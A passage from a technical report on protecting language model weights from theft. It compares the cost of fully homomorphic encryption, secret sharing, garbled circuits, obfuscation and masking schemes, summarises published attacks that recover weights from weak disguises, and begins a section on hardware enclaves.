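| Cerium | September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | Prefill | 370 s | Whole run |
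| Cerium | September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 B200s | Prefill | 43 s | Whole run |
| TurboFHE | November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | Prefill | 94.5 s | Whole run |
| TurboFHE | November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 H100s | Prefill | 25.3 s | Whole run |

EncryptedLLM, a 2025 system by Leo de Castro and colleagues, ran GPT-2 on a GPU more than 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor.

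Both decoding times are estimates. The Llama-2-7B estimate comes from timing the model's second layer and multiplying by 32. Yu and colleagues timed each operation in one Cachemir layer, added the times to get 3.02 seconds, and multiplied that by 32. Their total excludes choosing the next token. Zhang and colleagues describe an end-to-end run of THOR, but Jayashankar and colleagues list THOR among the systems that add up the times of separate components.

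Estimating inference time by adding up the times of its parts can miss large delays. NEXUS, an earlier system, reported such a total, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it omits the conversions between components, which pack their numbers in incompatible ways. Moving data can take even longer, and a sum could miss that time if it assumes all the data is already on the GPU. When Jayashankar and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one B200 GPU and let the standard driver fetch data as needed, prefill took 3,334 seconds. Keeping the most-used data on the GPU and loading each layer's weights in advance cut this to 275 seconds.

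MOAI averages 141 seconds per text, but it packs 256 texts into the same ciphertexts, and the whole batch takes about ten hours. All 256 texts must also use the same key. This could suit a hospital with many records to classify, but not a service whose users each send one question.

### The slowdown compared with ordinary inference

Jayashankar and colleagues timed ordinary and encrypted inference on the same type of GPU. The table shows their results for one H100, including those for ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

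| Model | Ordinary inference | Encrypted inference | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.003 s | 0.62 s | About 200 times |
| BERT-Base | 0.007 s | 36.1 s | About 5,000 times |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 s | 370 s | About 12,000 times |

The slowdown is smaller for small models partly because they leave most of the GPU idle during unencrypted inference. Unencrypted ResNet-20 took 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the H100 was less than twice as fast. Results from small networks therefore make FHE look more competitive than it is for language models.

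The 0.03 seconds measured for Llama-3-8B is about six times the minimum that an H100's specifications imply. Each token needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 128 tokens and 8 billion weights need about 2 trillion operations. An H100 can perform roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the calculation takes about 2 milliseconds. Reading the 16 gigabytes of weights from memory at 3.35 terabytes per second takes about 5 milliseconds. The chip can calculate while it reads, so the minimum is about 5 milliseconds.

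TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds on one H100, which is about 3,000 times the measured figure and 20,000 times the minimum. A busy service can beat this minimum by processing many prompts together and reading the weights once for all of them. The 2 milliseconds of arithmetic then set the limit, and TurboFHE takes about 45,000 times as long. Al Badawi and colleagues' estimate of four orders of magnitude falls in the middle of this range. TurboFHE has narrowed the gap since their survey appeared in May 2026, but not enough to change the conclusion.

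For decoding, an A100 can read the 16 gigabytes of weights in about 8 milliseconds, so Cachemir's 97 seconds per token is about 12,000 times slower. Ordinary services gain even more from batching during decoding, because reading the weights once can produce a token for each of 64 users. This widens the gap in GPU time per token to close to 800,000 times. FHE gains less from batching, because users with separate keys can't share a ciphertext.

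If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, a token that takes 97 seconds costs about 5 cents, and a thousand tokens cost about $54.

### Longer texts and larger models

Most of these tests use 128 tokens, but people often give language models whole documents. Gong and colleagues measured how processing time grows with text length. BERT-Base took 193 seconds for 128 tokens, 544 seconds for 512 and 5,036 seconds for 2,048, so a text 16 times as long took 26 times as long. Time grows faster than length because the attention block compares every token with every other. If Llama-3-8B followed the same pattern, TurboFHE would need about 40 minutes on one H100 for a 2,048-token prompt.

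The memory needed for the encrypted values that BERT-Base computes from the text grows even faster, from 0.67 gigabytes at 128 tokens to 53 gigabytes at 2,048. A user's evaluation keys take up another 20 gigabytes, regardless of the text's length.

The largest model in any of these tests has 8 billion weights, so figures for a trillion weights are extrapolations. Suppose the larger model has five times as many layers, each five times as wide. It then has 125 times as many weights, but only 25 times as many numbers pass between layers. The time to multiply by the weight matrices grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the time for bootstrapping and the approximated functions depends more on how many numbers pass between layers. Total time should therefore grow by a factor between 25 and 125. The table multiplies TurboFHE's prefill time on eight H100s and Cachemir's decoding time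 on one A100 by each of these two factors.

| Task | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights, 25 times slower | 1 trillion weights, 125 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process a 128-token prompt | 25 seconds | 11 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Produce one token | 97 seconds | 40 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Produce a 1,000-token answer | 27 hours | 28 days | 140 days |

Cachemir's breakdown suggests that decoding would fall within this range at about 77 minutes per token, or 54 days for a 1,000-token answer. The weight matrices take 0.69 of the 3.02 seconds for each layer, and the estimate comes from multiplying that part by 125 and the rest by 25.

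These estimates assume that the hardware can hold the larger model. At 125 times the size, Cerium's compressed weights would take up about 123 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 1,500 H100s. The host could keep the weights in cheaper memory and load them layer by layer, as Cerium does, but the transfers might then limit inference speed.

FHE slows inference even more for models that use only a subset of their weights for each token. Such a model chooses the subset based on the numbers that represent the token. Under FHE, the host can't see the choice, so the simplest approach is to run every part of the model and cancel the unwanted results. If the model normally uses a twentieth of its weights, this makes the matrix products another 20 times slower relative to ordinary inference.

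Long outputs are a problem even for a model with 8 billion weights. Models that reason step by step may write thousands of tokens before they answer. At Cachemir's speed, 20,000 tokens would take 22 days, or about 26 hours per 1,000 tokens, and the encrypted key-value cache would grow to more than 300 gigabytes. The estimate for the Llama-2-7B system is about 9 hours per 1,000 tokens, but that system uses eight GPUs.

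Tasks that need only one pass through the model are much more feasible. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest assessing disease risk from genetic data, finding relevant documents for a lawsuit, and checking bank transactions for money laundering. Each can be answered with a single score or label, and waiting a minute for it does little harm.

### Where the speedups came from

Progress is clearest for BERT-Base, because You et al. ran THOR's program on newer software and hardware with the same packing, approximations and encryption settings.

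| Change | Time | Speedup from this step |
|---|---|---|
| THOR as published, one A100 | 602 s | – |
| THOR's program on Cerium's software, one A100 | About 62 s | 9.7 times |
| THOR's program on TurboFHE, one A100 | 24.6 s | 2.5 times |
| One H100 instead of one A100 | 15.0 s | 1.6 times |
| Eight H100s | 4.9 s | 3.0 times |

The total speedup is about 122 times. Better software on the same type of chip contributed a factor of 24, and the newer chip and additional GPUs together contributed only a factor of five.

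Much of the software gain came from using the GPU more fully. An FHE program consists of thousands of small GPU tasks called kernels, many of which finish in 5 to 10 microseconds. Starting each kernel takes time, as does moving data to the GPU's main memory and back between kernels. Cerium's compiler merges kernels where it can do so safely. It uses 472 kernels for one bootstrapping operation, compared with 1,490 in Cheddar, a library whose designers merged kernels by hand. Merging made bootstrapping 3.3 times faster than running every step separately.

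Better memory management helped by a similar amount. Compressing the encoded weights cut Cerium's time for BERT-Base on one B200 from 266 seconds to 82. Planning where to store each intermediate result, instead of repeatedly reserving and releasing memory, cut it further to 33 seconds.

Better algorithms have also made encrypted inference faster. MOAI took an average of 284 seconds per text on the same type of A100 that THOR used, less than half of THOR's 602 seconds. About a third of the saving came from less bootstrapping, and most of the rest came from faster matrix products and approximated functions. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) reduced bootstrapping by up to 46% with simpler versions of softmax and normalisation. It ran the much smaller BERT-Tiny 1.4 times faster than earlier systems, with an accuracy loss of up to 1.5%.

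For Llama-3-8B, algorithms mattered more. Fan and colleagues cut the model's running time on one H100 from 1,652 to 366 seconds by replacing THOR's style of packing with their own. You and colleagues tested TurboFHE with two algorithms. With Cerium's algorithm, one layer took 10.6 seconds on one H100, or about 340 seconds for all 32 layers. With Sylph's algorithm, the whole model took 94.5 seconds, which is about 3.6 times faster. TurboFHE's automatic scheduling contributed much less. With Cerium's algorithm on eight H100s, TurboFHE was only 1.1 times faster than Cerium's own software.

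Encrypted inference on this model became almost twelve times faster in eleven months, with no change of chip. An early version of Cerium, from December 2025, took 295 seconds on eight H100s, according to *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*. The September 2026 version took 62 seconds on the same hardware, and TurboFHE took 25.3 seconds in November.

If this rate continued, FHE would catch up with today's ordinary inference in about four years, but it may well slow. Many of the software gains came from removing waste, and less waste remains. During bootstrapping, Cerium already keeps the GPU's processing units active 94% of the time, compared with 72% for Cheddar. Further large gains on one GPU would have to come from doing fewer operations, and compilers alone can't keep reducing the number indefinitely. New algorithms might reduce it further, but nobody can predict them from a trend that covers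 less than a year.

### Adding more GPUs

Adding GPUs speeds up encrypted inference, but less than proportionally. TurboFHE processes a Llama-3-8B prompt 3.7 times as fast on eight H100s as on one, so it uses more than twice as much total GPU time. On all five types of GPU that You and colleagues tested, eight GPUs were between 3.7 and 4 times as fast as one.

One reason is the size of encrypted data. Gong and colleagues calculate that sending the numbers for 1,024 tokens from one GPU to another takes about 2 megabytes in ordinary inference and 1.3 gigabytes under FHE. The other reason is that softmax and normalisation contain chains of bootstrapping operations that the host has to run in sequence, and extra GPUs do little to speed up each operation.

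Gong and colleagues report much better scaling for AEGIS, which ran BERT-Base almost 3.9 times as fast on four GPUs as on one. However, AEGIS still took 193 seconds on four A100s, while TurboFHE took 24.6 seconds on one. A slower program spends a smaller share of its time on communication, which makes its scaling look better.

Decoding is harder to split across GPUs because each step handles only one token. The Llama-2-7B system took an estimated 38 seconds per token on four RTX 4090s and 33 seconds on eight. Doubling the number of GPUs again would probably save even less. More GPUs would let a host serve more users at once, but each user would still wait about half a minute per token.

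### Purpose-built chips

GPUs are fast at ordinary inference partly because they have circuits for multiplying matrices of short numbers. The FHE systems above mostly use the GPU's general integer circuits instead. An H100 can perform about 33.5 trillion 32-bit integer operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of its rate for 16-bit matrix products. This helps explain why one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 3.6 times the H100's integer speed, processed the Llama-3-8B prompt slightly faster, in 85 seconds. A chip designed for FHE could devote most of its area to the arithmetic FHE needs.

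Researchers have designed such chips since about 2021, but most of the designs exist only in simulation. F1, from a team led by researchers at MIT, was the first programmable one, and in simulations it ran thousands of times faster than a four-core processor. Its successor, CraterLake, appeared in 2022 and could handle long computations with bootstrapping. Its designers estimated that it would be about 4,600 times as fast as a 32-core processor.

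The advantage over GPUs is much smaller. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium on eight B200 GPUs with published simulations of three designs, using bootstrapping, ResNet-20 and, where figures existed, BERT-Base. The GPUs roughly matched CraterLake. ARK, also from 2022, was 2.3 times as fast as the GPUs, and Cinnamon, a group of eight chips, was 4.4 times as fast.

These small tasks gain little from using eight GPUs instead of one. Eight B200s were only 1.9 times as fast as one for bootstrapping and 1.5 times as fast for ResNet-20. By this measure, one CraterLake chip would be less than twice as fast as one B200, and ARK about four times as fast. A newer manufacturing process could improve the older designs, so these figures are not an upper limit. But they do show that a chip thousands of times as fast as an ordinary processor may be less than ten times as fast as a GPU.

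According to Jayashankar and colleagues, the purpose-built designs also can't run models that exceed their own memory, such as Llama-3-8B, because they follow a fixed schedule and can't exchange data with a host computer's memory during a calculation. Another option is to add FHE circuits to an existing GPU, but GME, a proposal to do this with an AMD chip, was still more than ten times slower than the purpose-built designs.

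A working chip provides stronger evidence than a simulation. In February 2026, Intel demonstrated its Heracles chip, developed under DPRIVE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to build FHE accelerators. Intel reported that Heracles performs seven basic FHE operations roughly 1,000 to 5,500 times as fast as one of its Xeon server processors.

The Heracles figures are the manufacturer's measurements of single operations on a real chip, and the baseline is again an ordinary processor. Yu and colleagues found that moving Cachemir from a Xeon server to one A100 made a whole layer run 158 times faster. If the two Xeon baselines were equivalent, Heracles would be about 7 to 35 times as fast as an A100. This range is only a rough guide, because the processors, software and operations differ. A fair test would run the same language model on Heracles and on a current GPU.

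Heracles may not have enough memory to do well in that test. It has 48 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on an H100. Jayashankar and colleagues put the evaluation keys for a typical machine-learning task at 10 to 50 gigabytes, so the keys alone could fill it. Even Themis, which saves memory by encoding weights only when needed, would not fit. Heracles would have to load data from outside the chip during the calculation or divide the model among several chips, and the speed of those transfers would matter as much as the speed of its arithmetic.

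Companies such as Niobium and Optalysys are also developing FHE accelerators, but none of the language-model timings above was measured on one. An announced speedup is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, the encryption settings and whether the measured time includes moving data on and off the chip.

Speeding up bootstrapping alone would not be enough either. Cerium performs 5,890 bootstrapping operations for one Llama-3-8B prompt. At 19.5 milliseconds each on an H100, they take about 115 of the prefill's 370 seconds, so a chip that did them instantly would shorten the prefill by less than a third. In Cachemir, bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per layer, and removing it would still leave about 40 seconds per token.

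A chip that ran every part of the calculation ten times faster than an A100 would reduce Cachemir's 97 seconds per token to about 10. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer from an 8-billion-weight model would still take almost three hours. Producing ten tokens per second, a comfortable speed for a chat assistant, would require a speedup of nearly 1,000 times over Cachemir on an A100. That would take both new chips and much better algorithms, and a trillion-weight model would need a further speedup of 25 to 125 times.

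## Secret sharing, obfuscation and other cryptographic ways to hide weights

With FHE, one host does all the computing and someone else has to keep the decryption key. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) needs no such key, because it splits the weights among several servers, none of which can reconstruct them alone. Other methods disguise the weights so that a single host can run the model without reading them, but researchers have broken many of the fast ones.

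### Splitting a weight between two servers

In additive secret sharing, the owner splits each weight into random-looking numbers that add up to it, as threshold FHE does with the secret key. Modulo 1,000, as in the earlier examples, a weight of 3 might become 417 and 586, which add up to 1,003, or 3 modulo 1,000. The owner sends one share to server A and the other to server B. Either share could belong to any weight from 0 to 999, so a thief who copies everything on one server learns nothing about the weights' values, even with a quantum computer. The user splits the prompt in the same way.

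To add two shared numbers, each server adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder because the product includes terms that mix A's shares with B's. Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991, in which a helper picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, in advance and gives the servers shares of *a*, *b* and their product.

| | Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 3 | 417 | 586 |
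| Input *x* | 5 | 872 | 133 |
| Random number *a* | 993 | 600 | 393 |
| Random number *b* | 985 | 310 | 675 |
| Product *a·b* | 105 | 840 | 265 |

The servers then tell each other enough to work out w − a and x − b, which are 10 and 20 modulo 1,000. These differences reveal nothing about the weight or the input, because *a* and *b* are random. The product follows from school algebra:

w·x = (a + 10)(b + 20) = a·b + 10·b + 20·a + 200

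Each server computes this with its own shares, and only A adds the 200. A gets 840 + 3,100 + 12,000 + 200 = 16,140, or 140 modulo 1,000. B gets 265 + 6,750 + 7,860 = 14,875, or 875 modulo 1,000. The two results add up to 1,015, or 15 modulo 1,000, which is the correct product, and neither server has held the 3, the 5 or the 15.

At the end, both servers send their shares of the answer to the user, who adds them. Unlike in encrypted-weight FHE, the owner doesn't have to decrypt anything. The shares are also fairly compact. With 64-bit shares, a trillion weights take up 8 terabytes per server, compared with at least 13.5 terabytes in the FHE formats above.

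### Why the servers exchange so many messages

A matrix product involves millions of multiplications, but the servers can exchange all the differences together, so a linear layer takes only one or two rounds of messages. The weights don't change between prompts, so the servers can also exchange the masked weights once and reuse them.

Softmax, SiLU and normalisation need far more rounds because they involve comparisons, exponentials and divisions. To tell whether a shared number is positive, the servers must work out whether its shares wrap around the modulus, which depends on every digit. They work through the digits and carries much as in school addition, and each multiplication of shared values requires another exchange. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that a typical nonlinear layer needs dozens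 of rounds. They cite earlier studies in which these layers took 75–90% of the total time.

Faster chips don't reduce the time servers spend waiting for each other's messages. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each needs 100 rounds of messages. If a round takes 10 milliseconds between two data centres, the servers spend 32 seconds per token waiting. Within one building, where a round might take 0.1 milliseconds, the wait falls to about a third of a second. But servers in one building are more likely to have the same administrators, who could combine the shares.

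### Who runs the servers

The weights stay secret only if nobody obtains both shares. The helper must also stay independent, because anyone who knows that *a* is 993 can add the revealed difference of 10 and recover the weight. The servers can jointly generate the random numbers without a helper, but this takes more work.

An owner that rents cloud servers could place the shares with two competing companies, so that an intruder would have to break into both. If the model runs on a customer's premises, the owner could keep one share on its own server, which would then have to help produce every token. A developer that runs both servers itself gains protection only if no single employee or intruder can control both.

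The owner can also refresh the shares regularly. Adding 250 to A's share and subtracting it from B's gives 667 and 336, which still add up to 3 modulo 1,000. A thief who stole A's old share of 417 and later steals B's new share gets 753 instead of 3, so the thief has to steal both shares between one refresh and the next.

Most published MPC systems don't use this arrangement. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveys 62 systems for transformers, including some that use only FHE. It classifies 49 as protecting both the prompt and the model, but it defines model privacy as hiding the weights from the client. In the usual two-party design, the user runs one computer and the model's owner runs the other, which holds the readable weights, so the system doesn't protect them from an intruder on the owner's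 machine. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol, and only four defend against parties that deviate from it.

### Times and traffic for language models

The table gives the results that Das and colleagues collected for three well-known systems. PUMA splits the weights among three servers, any two of which could reconstruct them.

| System | Weights in the model | Who can read the weights | Time per token | Traffic per token |
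|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | No single server | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7 to 13 billion | The owner's server | 23–38 s, excluding preparation | 12–19 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | The owner's server | 832 s | 5.6 GB |

SIGMA's time doesn't include sending keys to the parties. Each query needs 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys from a trusted dealer. Sending them over the 9.4-gigabit network that Das and colleagues assume takes about four to six minutes, roughly nine times as long as the calculation itself.

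The systems also use different hardware and security assumptions, so the table can't be used to rank them. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs in their survey and found only one with directly comparable published results. The table does show that MPC takes tens of seconds to several minutes per token, which is not clearly faster than the 97 seconds Cachemir takes under FHE.

Progress on model size has been slow. When Das and colleagues closed their survey in July 2026, the largest model run with a conventional design was still SIGMA's, with 13 billion weights. CryptoMoE ran a model with 16.4 billion weights, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion for each token. FLUTE reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the model. For a fully protected model of that size, Das and colleagues project about 27 minutes per token with PUMA's method and about two minutes with SIGMA's,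 plus 1.4 terabytes of keys for SIGMA's. Both projections go well beyond any measured model, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

The fastest recent results come from systems that don't hide the weights. If both servers know that a weight is 3, A can triple its share, 872, and B can triple its share, 133, without exchanging a message. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a competition-winning system with public weights that predicts in under 10 milliseconds how a secret drug molecule interacts with a known protein. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports running language models 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, also with public weights. Keeping the weights secret would require much of the communication that these systems avoid.

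### Garbled circuits

Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao proposed in the 1980s, need only a few rounds of messages. One party, the garbler, writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates and replaces the 0 and 1 on every wire with random labels. It then encrypts each gate's table so that a pair of input labels decrypts only the correct output label. The other party gets the labels for its own input through oblivious transfer, which hides that input from the garbler. It then evaluates the circuit gate by gate without knowing what the labels mean.

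In *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques*, Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov (2025) ran the same two-layer network with garbled circuits and with CKKS, a fully homomorphic encryption scheme. The network has only three inputs and takes 0.24 milliseconds to run without encryption. Garbled circuits were about 161 times slower than that, and CKKS was more than 20,000 times slower. Garbled circuits used 11 megabytes of memory on each side, while CKKS needed about a gigabyte on the server. The server could read the weights in both cases.

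The setup of this comparison favoured garbled circuits, because both parties ran on one machine, where messages took almost no time, and the CKKS version filled only three of its 8,192 slots. Garbled circuits handle large matrices poorly. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes roughly 100 gates with encrypted tables, and a standard method uses 32 bytes per gate. Llama-3-8B needs about 8 billion multiplications to produce one token, so the tables for that token would take up about 25 terabytes.

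An owner could turn a model, including its weights, into a garbled circuit and send it to the host, which could then evaluate the circuit without reading the weights. But a garbled circuit is safe for only one input, so the owner would have to prepare a new one for every token, which takes more work than running the model.

### Functional encryption and obfuscation

Functional encryption would remove this limit. A functional key reveals only the result of one chosen calculation on the encrypted data, rather than the data itself. The owner could encrypt the weights once and give the host a key that reveals only the model's answer to a prompt. The host could then get each answer without consulting a key holder.

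Practical functional encryption schemes cover only simple formulas, such as sums of products. In 2018, Edouard Dufour-Sans, Romain Gay and David Pointcheval used one to classify images of handwritten digits, but they encrypted the images, not the weights. Using such a scheme layer by layer would also show the host each layer's output. With enough inputs and outputs of a linear layer, the host could find the layer's weights by solving linear equations.

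Indistinguishability obfuscation is a more ambitious method that turns a program into an unreadable version with the same outputs. If two programs of equal size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. This guarantee is weaker than hiding everything except the program's outputs, which a 2001 paper proved impossible for programs in general. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

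The programs that researchers have obfuscated so far are far smaller than a neural network. In 2017, Brent Carmer, Alex Malozemoff and Mariana Raykova obfuscated a pseudorandom function, a small program that scrambles its input with a secret key. It used a 64-bit key and took a 12-bit input, which is shorter than the 17 bits needed to specify one token for Llama-3-8B. Obfuscating the program took just under four hours, and running it once took about an hour.

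Even a fast obfuscator would prevent only part of the harm from theft, because a stolen obfuscated model still runs. The thief couldn't read the weights and would probably find it hard to retrain the model, but could query it without limits or monitoring by the developer. The same applies to functional encryption if the thief copies the encrypted weights along with the host's key. FHE's separate decryption step is inconvenient, but it lets the owner refuse to decrypt outputs for a thief.

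### Permuted models and shuffled values

Other methods rearrange the model instead of encrypting it, which takes much less computation. Suppose one layer produces two numbers, and the next multiplies them by 2 and 5 and adds the results. Swapping the two numbers and swapping the weights to match gives the same answer. A real layer has thousands of such numbers, so an owner can reorder them in an enormous number of ways without slowing the model.

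Equivariant Encryption, from the company Nesa, builds on this idea. A secure server transforms the model once, and the user's software replaces each token number using a secret mapping. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports almost no slowdown. The paper bases the method's security on the number of possible transformations, not on a hard mathematical problem.

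A large number of keys is weak evidence of security. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to substitute one letter of the alphabet for another, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles because each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces. A fixed mapping of tokens preserves frequencies in the same way. More importantly, a weight thief doesn't need to undo the transformation. The transformed model computes the same function, so a thief who has a copy of it and the token mapping has a working model.

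Other systems shuffle the numbers that pass between layers. *PermLLM* (2024) combines shuffling with MPC. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFHIRE, which combines it with FHE. In SAFHIRE, the server holds the weights unencrypted. It computes the linear layers on encrypted data and shuffles the results before returning them, to hide the weights from the user. The user decrypts the results, applies the nonlinear functions and sends the outputs back encrypted. This avoids bootstrapping and made inference 1.5 to 10.5 times faster than with an earlier FHE system.

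PermLLM acknowledges that shuffling isn't perfectly secure but considers it safe in practice because there are so many possible orders. Li and colleagues found that an attacker can get around this by sending nearly identical inputs, so that the values inside the model barely change. If one reply contains 0.31, 2.70 and −1.20 and the next contains −1.21, 0.32 and 2.69, the attacker can easily see which numbers belong together. After matching many replies, the attacker solves equations for the weights. The recovered weights are in a different order from the originals but compute the same results.

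The attack recovered close copies of the weights of two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, for about $1 in queries. Li and colleagues didn't test it on SAFHIRE, which also relies on rounding and encryption noise. Still, the result undermines the argument that the weights are safe because there are too many possible orders to guess, since the attacker doesn't need to guess the order.

### Masked weights on an untrusted GPU

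Some systems use obfuscation to protect weights from the host. A small enclave disguises the weights, sends them to an ordinary GPU for the matrix products, and corrects the results. If the enclave adds a random matrix *R* to the weights *W*, the GPU returns X·W + X·R for an input *X*, and the enclave subtracts X·R.

A fully random *R* would hide the weights well, but computing X·R takes as much work as computing X·W, so the enclave would gain nothing. Designers therefore use disguises that take less computation to remove. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that many published schemes combine just four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a matrix with a simple repeated structure.

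Zhou and colleagues then broke this whole family for models that developers had fine-tuned from a public one. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. If a public column is (3, 4) and the secret version is (3.1, 3.9), scaling the secret version to (31, 39) still leaves it pointing in almost the same direction as the public column, so an attacker can match the two. The other operations also leave enough of these directions visible for the attack to work. After some further training on a small amount of data, the stolen copies performed about as well as the originals. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that withstood this attack, but they didn't test it against any others and don't claim it is secure in general.

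Another method also breaks ArrowCloak, one of the schemes they attacked. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reconstructs the protected weights from their disguised version and the public starting model, without sending any queries. Both attacks need a public starting model, which doesn't exist for a leading company's model trained from scratch.

The attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) doesn't have this limitation. It targets systems that save computation by building every mask from a few fixed vectors. Suppose the secret numbers are 5 and 7 and every mask is a multiple of (1, 2). A mask of (30, 60) turns them into 35 and 67. Twice the first number minus the second is 3 both before and after masking, because the mask cancels out. Saini and colleagues collected many masked values, worked out which combinations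 cancel the masks, and used them to find the secret order of the weights. This took about six minutes for one layer of Llama-3-8B, and the attack also works on models with 405 billion weights.

Talaria, a later system, also builds its masks from a fixed set of vectors, but uses them to hide the prompt. The cloud company holds readable weights, and the user controls an enclave that masks the numbers it sends to the company's GPUs. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* that masking cut the share of tokens an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34%. Their main theorem assumes that every number gets its own independent random mask, but the masks in their protocol are random combinations of fewer public vectors than there are numbers to hide. The company can therefore cancel the masks as in the example and learn something about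 the prompt. How much text it could recover this way is an open question.

*Amulet* (2025) offers a proof that its disguised weights leak no information about the originals. Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much information as the secret, so an enclave that stores much less than the full model can't provide perfect secrecy for all of it. Amulet's proof may still cover a narrower kind of leakage, but that wouldn't rule out theft of a working model.

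### Masks based on hard problems

A mask that only looks random can be easy to remove and still have a sound security argument. *Maverick*, by Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), builds such masks from learning parity with noise, a relative of LWE. The user picks a long list that is almost entirely zeros and multiplies it by a public matrix. The result is a mask that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the list. To remove the mask's effect, the user only has to combine a few columns of a precomputed table.

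Maverick hides the prompt and uses public weights. Merbaum and colleagues compare it with MOSAIC, which relies on similar hard problems but hides both the prompt and the model from untrusted GPUs. In MOSAIC, a trusted GPU, for example one in an enclave, handles the masks and sends most of the arithmetic to the untrusted GPUs. In tests on Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, MOSAIC used three untrusted GPUs, and its trusted side spent 43 milliseconds per token. Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster with one untrusted GPU, not counting the time to prepare its masks.

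MOSAIC is the most promising design here for hiding weights at a useful speed, since it works on a large model and doesn't depend on a scrambling trick. However, it adds noise to the outputs and doesn't check the GPUs' results. It also still needs a trusted machine to hold the secrets, so it reduces an enclave's work but doesn't replace the enclave.

### Proofs that the host ran the right model

Zero-knowledge proofs are sometimes grouped with these methods because they also involve secret weights. They let a host convince a user that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. But the host needs the readable weights to produce the proof, so they don't protect the weights from someone who has broken into the host. The proofs are also slow. Merbaum and colleagues cite Anthropic's FlashProve, which takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token from the 400-billion-weight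 Llama 4 and about 21 seconds to verify it.

Verifiable outsourcing is faster because the weights are public. Suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the host multiplies it by the input (5, 1) to get 7 and 19. A user can add the rows in advance to get (4, 6), then compute 4 × 5 + 6 × 1 = 26 and check that this equals 7 + 19. Real protocols use secret random combinations of rows, so a dishonest host can't choose wrong answers with the right sum. With Maverick's checks, a laptop received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4. Gupta and colleagues' system lets a user check answers from Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of local storage, instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model.

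These methods let a user check that the host ran the promised model. They don't stop theft, because a host can do every calculation correctly and still copy the weights. Proofs would help an owner worried about theft mainly against a host that cheats in encrypted-weight FHE. But that host would have to prove a calculation thousands of times larger than ordinary inference, which FlashProve already takes a minute per token to prove.

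## How hardware enclaves protect weights, and what they cost

A model in an enclave runs on readable weights, so it avoids the extra computation that FHE and MPC need. With well-configured software, an enclave typically reduces a GPU's output by a few per cent, but some common configurations reduce it by more than a third.

### Isolation from the operating system and hypervisor

On an ordinary server, the core of the operating system can read every program's memory. Cloud companies also run a hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual machines and can read the memory of each.

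A processor with enclave support blocks both from the enclave's memory. It also disables debugging features such as breakpoints, which an administrator could otherwise use to watch the program run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that software alone can't enforce these rules, because other privileged software could bypass them.

Among the main enclave technologies, Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TDX is considerably easier to use than SGX for complex AI software. However, with TDX the owner of the weights has to trust everything inside the virtual machine.

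| Technology | What it isolates | What the owner has to trust besides the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | That part, and usually a small supporting library |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The operating system and all software in it |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate virtual machine with one channel to its host | The software in it, and Amazon's hypervisor |
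| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | The GPU's processing units and a protected part of its memory | NVIDIA's firmware, and the virtual machine that controls the GPU |

Amazon supplies Nitro's isolation and also runs the cloud. It says its own staff cannot get into the system, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed that claim. Still, a chip made by Intel or AMD gives more independence to an owner who wants protection from the cloud company itself.

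None of these technologies stops a hostile host from switching the enclave off. That interrupts the service but doesn't reveal the weights.

### Where the weights are readable

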